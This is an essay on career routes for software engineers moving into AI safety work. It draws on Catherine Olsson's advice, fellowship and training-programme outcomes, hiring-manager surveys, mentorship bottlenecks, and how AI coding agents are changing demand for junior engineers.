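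This advice assumes that AI could plausibly transform society by the end of the 2030s. Qureshi (2026) interviewed Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, about three scenarios, ranging from artificial general intelligence by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. Todd thought that not everyone needs to plan for the fastest scenario, and that a new graduate and a senior official should time their efforts differently. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish between 2031 and 2033. In the fastest scenario, only the research from the first two years would come in time, so the choice of topic matters more than it did when Olsson gave her advice.

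### The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship

Olsson later ran Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship, a scholarship programme for doctoral students, with Daniel Dewey. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum as catherio, she corrected someone who had described the fellows as early-career AI safety researchers, which most of them were not. She told another commenter, Ryan, to think of the fellowship as a community and not just a set of separate scholarships, and as a project that would take several years to build.

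A commenter called anon-a responded to Olsson's correction by saying that if Open Philanthropy did not expect fellows to do safety research, its justification for funding them must be quite different. Ryan had been puzzled by the programme for some time, and pointed out that the benefits of a community might still depend on whether its members' research was relevant. Olsson had offered to explain more in a call, and Ryan planned to accept.

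The fellowship fits her belief that safety research benefits from contact with the rest of ML. It would have justified its cost if enough fellows later turned to safety problems, or influenced colleagues who did. Neither she nor her critics could know at the time whether that would happen, and Ryan wanted to see the results over the following years.

### Practice and impact

The advice to make a plan for impact can work badly for beginners, who can't yet have much impact. On the podcast, Olsson cited a post by the researcher Andrew Critch about people who feel they must contribute to AI safety immediately. They can persuade themselves that their work is extremely relevant when it isn't. She said it was fine for people to spend time learning what they needed before contributing.

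She returned to this in 2019, in a reply to *3 cultural infrastructure ideas from MAPLE*, a post about habits at a monastic community in Vermont. She wrote that a "practice mindset" and an "impact mindset" felt "very directly in tension" to her. She suspected that this was why communities devoted to saving the world might offer too few chances to practise leadership when little is at stake. She was describing her own experience of leadership and did not mention ML, but the same problem can arise in a first research job. People learn to debug and choose experiments by making mistakes, which is harder when they believe every week's work must have an impact.

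A beginner can ease the tension by deciding before taking a job whether it is for practice or for impact. If it is for practice, they can judge it by who will teach them and what they will be able to do after a year, and they don't need to explain how the project protects humanity. If it is for impact, they need the specific plan Olsson demands. The objection about speeding up AI applies in both cases, because a company can use code written for practice.

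## Whether safety teams lack engineers, and who can take this route

Olsson's advice works only if safety teams have jobs for engineers and ordinary engineers can get them. Wiblin asked her what fraction of software developers could move into work like hers or Ziegler's. She replied, "I'm going to go out on a limb and say most".

Her wording makes clear that she was guessing, and she was answering a question about ability. Her estimate could be right even if very few people make the move, because an engineer who can learn ML may still not find a team with room for another person.

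### What she added to the estimate

The first barrier she mentioned was time, since someone with other obligations or no savings can't easily stop work for three months to retrain. This was one reason she suggested learning ML in an existing job. She told people who couldn't take the time off not to blame themselves, because not everyone has that flexibility. Ziegler agreed that he had been privileged to be able to spend a couple of months retraining.

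Olsson also stressed the role of luck, which she credited for much of her own move to OpenAI. She thought people could improve their chances by talking to researchers or writing blog posts that caught the researchers' attention, but she told those who were struggling that they might have the skills and lack only an opportunity. That may well be true of many of them, but a rejected applicant cannot tell bad timing from a gap in ability unless the employer explains the decision.

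Olsson said that ML was "not that hard" but could be very frustrating, and Ziegler said that engineers need to tolerate this. When Wiblin asked for failure stories, Ziegler described a couple of people who had done trials on OpenAI's safety team. They were smart and good at software engineering, but they found ML too much of a pain and decided not to continue. One of them went to work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead. The people Olsson most often saw fail had read widely without a particular job in mind. Neither Olsson nor Ziegler described a competent engineer who worked hard at ML and could not learn it. That fits Olsson's estimate, though Ziegler's examples suggest that some engineers who could do the job would not want it.

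Olsson's and Ziegler's careers can't show how often this route works without a count of how many people tried it. Ziegler doubted that many people had attempted anything like his six weeks of preparation. The podcast had also invited them because they had succeeded, a problem Wiblin raised himself. Neither was a typical developer. Both had studied computer science at MIT, and Ziegler had done strong undergraduate research, helping to prove that a file system would never lose its users' data.

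### What training programmes report

Several training programmes now publish what happens to their participants. ARENA runs a five-week course in ML skills for safety work. Of the 33 participants in autumn 2024, four had full-time safety jobs when the course ended, and another 24 were applying or planned to. In ARENA's sixth course, four people had confirmed offers, some of them to continue work they already had, and 23 were applying or planned to. The seventh course, in January and February 2026, took 29 people in person. By the end of the eighth course, six participants had confirmed full-time positions.

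Four out of 33 is only 12%, but few people finish a short course with a job already arranged. A count taken a year later would be a much better measure of whether the course works.

Research fellowships report better results. They typically give a newcomer a project and an experienced mentor for several months. MATS, one of the best known, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of roughly three years of writing on hiring, cites MATS's own figure that 80% of its alumni who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. The reviewer doubts that fellowships in general do much better than this and expects short or remote ones to do worse. Anthropic reports that more than 40% of the first group in its fellowship for engineers and researchers later joined the company full-time.

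These results are for people who had already passed a very selective application process. According to the same review, many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* is about the Pivotal fellowship, which grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. If a programme admits 3% of its applicants and 80% of those stay in the field, about 2.4 of every 100 applicants get into safety work through it.

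That figure doesn't measure how many engineers could do the work, because the applicants also include students and researchers, and people rejected by one programme may be accepted by another. Selection is also imprecise. Some programmes receive thousands of applications and can spend very little time on each, and according to the review, even the best methods of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well. The numbers therefore don't settle Olsson's claim about ability, but they do show that an engineer should not take "most" to mean that they are likely to get in.

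### From too few engineers to too few supervisors

In 2018 Ziegler's team at OpenAI was short of engineers. He was its first research engineer, and he took over implementation work from Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, which gave them more time to design safety methods. He thought that if OpenAI had not hired him, the team would have had one engineer fewer for at least half a year. A second engineer had started two weeks before the interview, and a third was due to start the week after it.

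Olsson said her team at Google was instead "bottle-necked on mentorship ability". There was plenty more to do, but the people who knew how to do it were already spending as much time as they wanted on training others. She was trying to become a mentor herself as fast as she could. She also said research teams needed people who were both technically competent and good managers, and that such people were hard to find. By her description, more engineers would not have helped her team much, even though she published a guide for engineers that same month.

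Three years later, in 2021, Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, made the best-known argument that safety organisations were short of engineers in particular. His test was whether someone could write a substantial pull request (a proposed code change that maintainers review before accepting) for a major ML library. 80,000 Hours still quotes a version of the test, in which a hiring manager at Anthropic would want to interview an engineer straight away if they could add a complex feature or fix a very serious bug with a few weeks' work.

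The test requires no degree, publication or background in safety, but it is still demanding, because the large ML libraries are complicated and a newcomer has to understand a good deal of existing code before changing any of it. Google DeepMind's safety team suggested testing whether an applicant could reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours, which is closer to Olsson's guide.

By 2024 the demand had become more specific. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), based on 31 interviews, reports that the large AI companies wanted "Iterators", its name for strong experimenters. The companies had a backlog of experiments, but they wanted people with experience and a background in ML.

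Engineers were not listed among the hardest people to find in a later survey of people running leading organisations in the field, reported in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025). Respondents had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. This is evidence against a shortage of engineers but not against demand for them, because a team can want engineers and have no trouble finding them.

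MATS offers an explanation based on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Many talented junior people were entering the field, but there were too few senior researchers to supervise them. Each senior researcher can guide only a few people properly, so an organisation with money for more staff may still be unable to take on beginners, and instead hires people who need little supervision. Some larger organisations had supervisors to spare but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount. MATS trains junior researchers and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard they are to place. However, its report summarises impressions and doesn't give the number of interviewees who made each point.

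BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly found that hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently, which for engineers meant making good design decisions on complex systems. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a small count of public vacancies at eight safety organisations, classed 6% as open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles.

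Employers have still been advertising for engineers. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security vacancies from the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. Software engineering was among the main skills for 20.7% of all the postings and for 39.2% of the 645 at AI companies, compared with 37.1% for research and 48.7% for information security at those companies. Nearly half of the software engineering postings also called for research skills. The postings show demand for engineers, but not how many good applicants employers had.

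There is less evidence on applicants. BlueDot Impact's event page *AI Safety Needs Generalists* cites two analyses that found dozens of qualified applicants for research posts but often only a few for other posts. In one of them, *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, Topaz and colleagues (2026) argue that the field is now held back by a lack of programme managers, operations staff and leaders, because nearly all its training routes lead to research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites anecdotal reports that these openings can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

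"Research posts" is a loose category, and the comparison doesn't separate engineers from scientists. Even so, an engineer who applies for a post with dozens of qualified candidates can't assume, as Ziegler could in 2018, that the team would otherwise leave the post unfilled. The case for taking the job then depends on whether the engineer is clearly better than the next candidate.

In its current article on technical safety careers, parts of which date from 2022 and 2023, 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply now for jobs contributing to experimental research, even without an ML background. It also warns that a shortage of managers makes jobs hard to get. Both can be true if a team would welcome one more excellent engineer but has nobody free to train an average one.

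This evidence suggests the route is now easiest for people with several years of engineering experience, particularly those who have managed others. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes research managers as especially hard to find and says they don't have to be great researchers themselves.

MATS found that the leading AI companies separate safety research from the work of building its results into products. An engineer on the product side might have to reduce a model's harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions. This takes senior engineering skills, and the companies tend to fill such jobs with their own engineers, who already know their systems. An outsider may therefore have to join as an ordinary engineer and transfer later. The objection that the first job speeds up AI development applies to this route.

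### Network bandwidth

Olsson returned to the shortage of mentors in 2019, when she commented on *Dealing with Network Constraints (My Model of EA Careers)*, a forum post by Raemon. Raemon argued that jobs in effective altruism were hard to get less because of skill than because of "network bandwidth", the limited capacity of people already in the field to get to know newcomers. New organisations often have no money or time for a proper hiring process, so the founders work with people they know. Raemon had joined the team behind the discussion site LessWrong when it had two members, who both already had a good idea of what Raemon could do. The team had since hired about one person a year.

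Raemon guessed that there were between 5 and 30 such organisations, which together hired between 5 and 100 people a year. Newcomers could start their own projects, but they would make mistakes that an experienced person could have warned them about, and experienced people had limited time.

Olsson, writing as catherio, called the concept helpful. She compared it to "mentorship bandwidth", but thought it also covered access to face-to-face conversation with people who know a field's "oral tradition", its unwritten knowledge. In her comment, she did not address Raemon's claim that skill matters less than contacts.

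Hiring in 2025 still worked partly in this way. According to MATS, the strongest signal for employers was having worked with a candidate or hearing a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. They learned less from interviews, credentials and even publications. This helps explain why fellowships matter so much, since a mentor watches a fellow work for months. It also explains why a long career elsewhere can count for surprisingly little. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in technology, law, policy and other areas, who described entering AI safety as their most complicated career change.

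Olsson's advice to send a study plan to someone on the team is sensible, because it starts a working relationship before the person applies. But replying takes up researchers' scarce time. A researcher who can answer ten such emails a month probably can't answer a thousand, so the advice is likely to work less well as more people follow it.

### What AI agents change

Olsson described four kinds of skill (ordinary software engineering, ML implementation, research direction and ML theory) when people still wrote nearly all research code by hand. AI agents now do much of the software engineering and ML implementation.

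MATS interviewed teams at leading AI companies whose way of working had "completely changed" in three years, with agents building entire features. Senior engineers got more out of the agents than junior ones because they noticed when generated code was badly designed and told the agent how to correct it. Junior engineers tended to accept the code they received, and somebody later had to rewrite it. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. A reader asked whether anyone had checked the forecasts in the 2024 report and was told that nobody had done so formally.

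In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS discusses an effect that seems to point the other way. Coding agents lower the engineering barrier to research, so people with good ideas and modest programming skills can run more of their own experiments. Both effects hurt applicants whose only strength is turning someone else's idea into code. A researcher who can have an agent write the code has less reason to hire a person to do it.

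Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours was more encouraging, telling Qureshi in May 2026 that engineers who review AI-generated code were busier and more valuable than ever. Todd agrees with MATS about senior engineers, but his point offers little to someone who cannot yet tell good code from bad.

Research direction, the third kind of skill, may hold its value for longer. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more everyday experiments. Few engineers can create new lines of research early in a career, but they can practise what MATS calls research taste, which means spotting promising directions, keeping a project to a sensible size and deciding what to do next without constant guidance. MATS considers research taste perhaps the most essential skill for technical work, and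 the most elusive.

MATS also suggests that the ability to check AI-generated work will become more valuable. In ML research, this ability is mostly part of implementation, the second kind of skill, so engineers still have a reason to learn implementation even when an agent writes the code. Olsson's sanity tests are well suited to this checking because they test what a system can do without relying on the programmer's description of it.

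Agents also change how an engineer should use the exercises in Olsson's guide. A working implementation of DQN was once evidence that an applicant could write and debug one, but an agent can now produce it. An applicant can still demonstrate skill by explaining why an earlier version failed and which measurement revealed the fault.
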